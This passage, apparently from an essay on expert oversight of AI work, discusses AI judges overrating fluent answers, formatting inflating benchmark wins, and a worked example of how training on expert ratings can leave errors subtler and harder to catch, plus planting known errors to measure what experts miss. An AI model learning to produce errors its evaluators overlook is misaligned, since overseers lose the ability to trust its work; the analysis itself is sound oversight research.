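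The voting specialists in this system were also all the same model. If that model lacks information about a drug interaction, its simulated pharmacist will lack it too. Using models from different companies should help, but they may still share errors common in their training texts.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The case for expert supervision depends largely on the idea that people can recognize good work they couldn't have produced themselves. This is true of some tasks. An accountant may need a day to find out why two ledgers differ, but only a minute to confirm the explanation.

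Some evidence suggests this holds for harder judgments too. Bassett and colleagues showed more senior panels both diagnoses for 20 cases in which their expert panels and the AI models disagreed most. The results suggested that the AI's diagnoses were better than the first panels'. So senior doctors could apparently recognize a better diagnosis than their colleagues had reached, although these cases were unusual and the senior panels could also be wrong.

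Experts can also find faults in fluent work that an AI judge overrates. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested AI models on part of the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o scored their work much higher than the examining committee did, especially for logic and use of legal provisions, where the committee found many weaknesses. Newer AI judges may be better, but Li and colleagues report similar problems in medicine, where AI judges sometimes reward fluent writing despite factual errors.

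The objection is that training can make a model's work harder to check. Training on experts' ratings rewards a model for whatever the experts approve of, including mistakes they don't notice. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive.

Suppose an AI makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones in every 1,000 answers. Experts catch 80% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, and training removes the same percentage of each kind. The AI then makes half as many errors, 20 obvious and 80 subtle. But experts now catch only 32 of those 100, whereas they caught 100 of the original 200. A developer who counted only the errors that experts caught would think the error rate had fallen by 68%, when it had fallen by 50%.

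The appearance of AI output may already influence experts' ratings. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that models such as Claude Opus 4.1 owed their high win rates on GDPval largely to tasks that required formatted files, such as PDFs and spreadsheets. They did much worse against humans on plain-text tasks. Good formatting is part of professional work, so the experts may have been right to reward it, but a well-formatted spreadsheet can still contain a wrong formula.

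Developers can estimate how many errors their experts miss by planting known errors in the AI's work, as Dong and colleagues did with its scores, and counting how many the experts catch. If the experts catch 44% of the planted errors and confirm 22 of the AI's own errors, the AI probably made about 50. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the AI's own. As training removes the obvious mistakes, developers will need to plant subtler ones.
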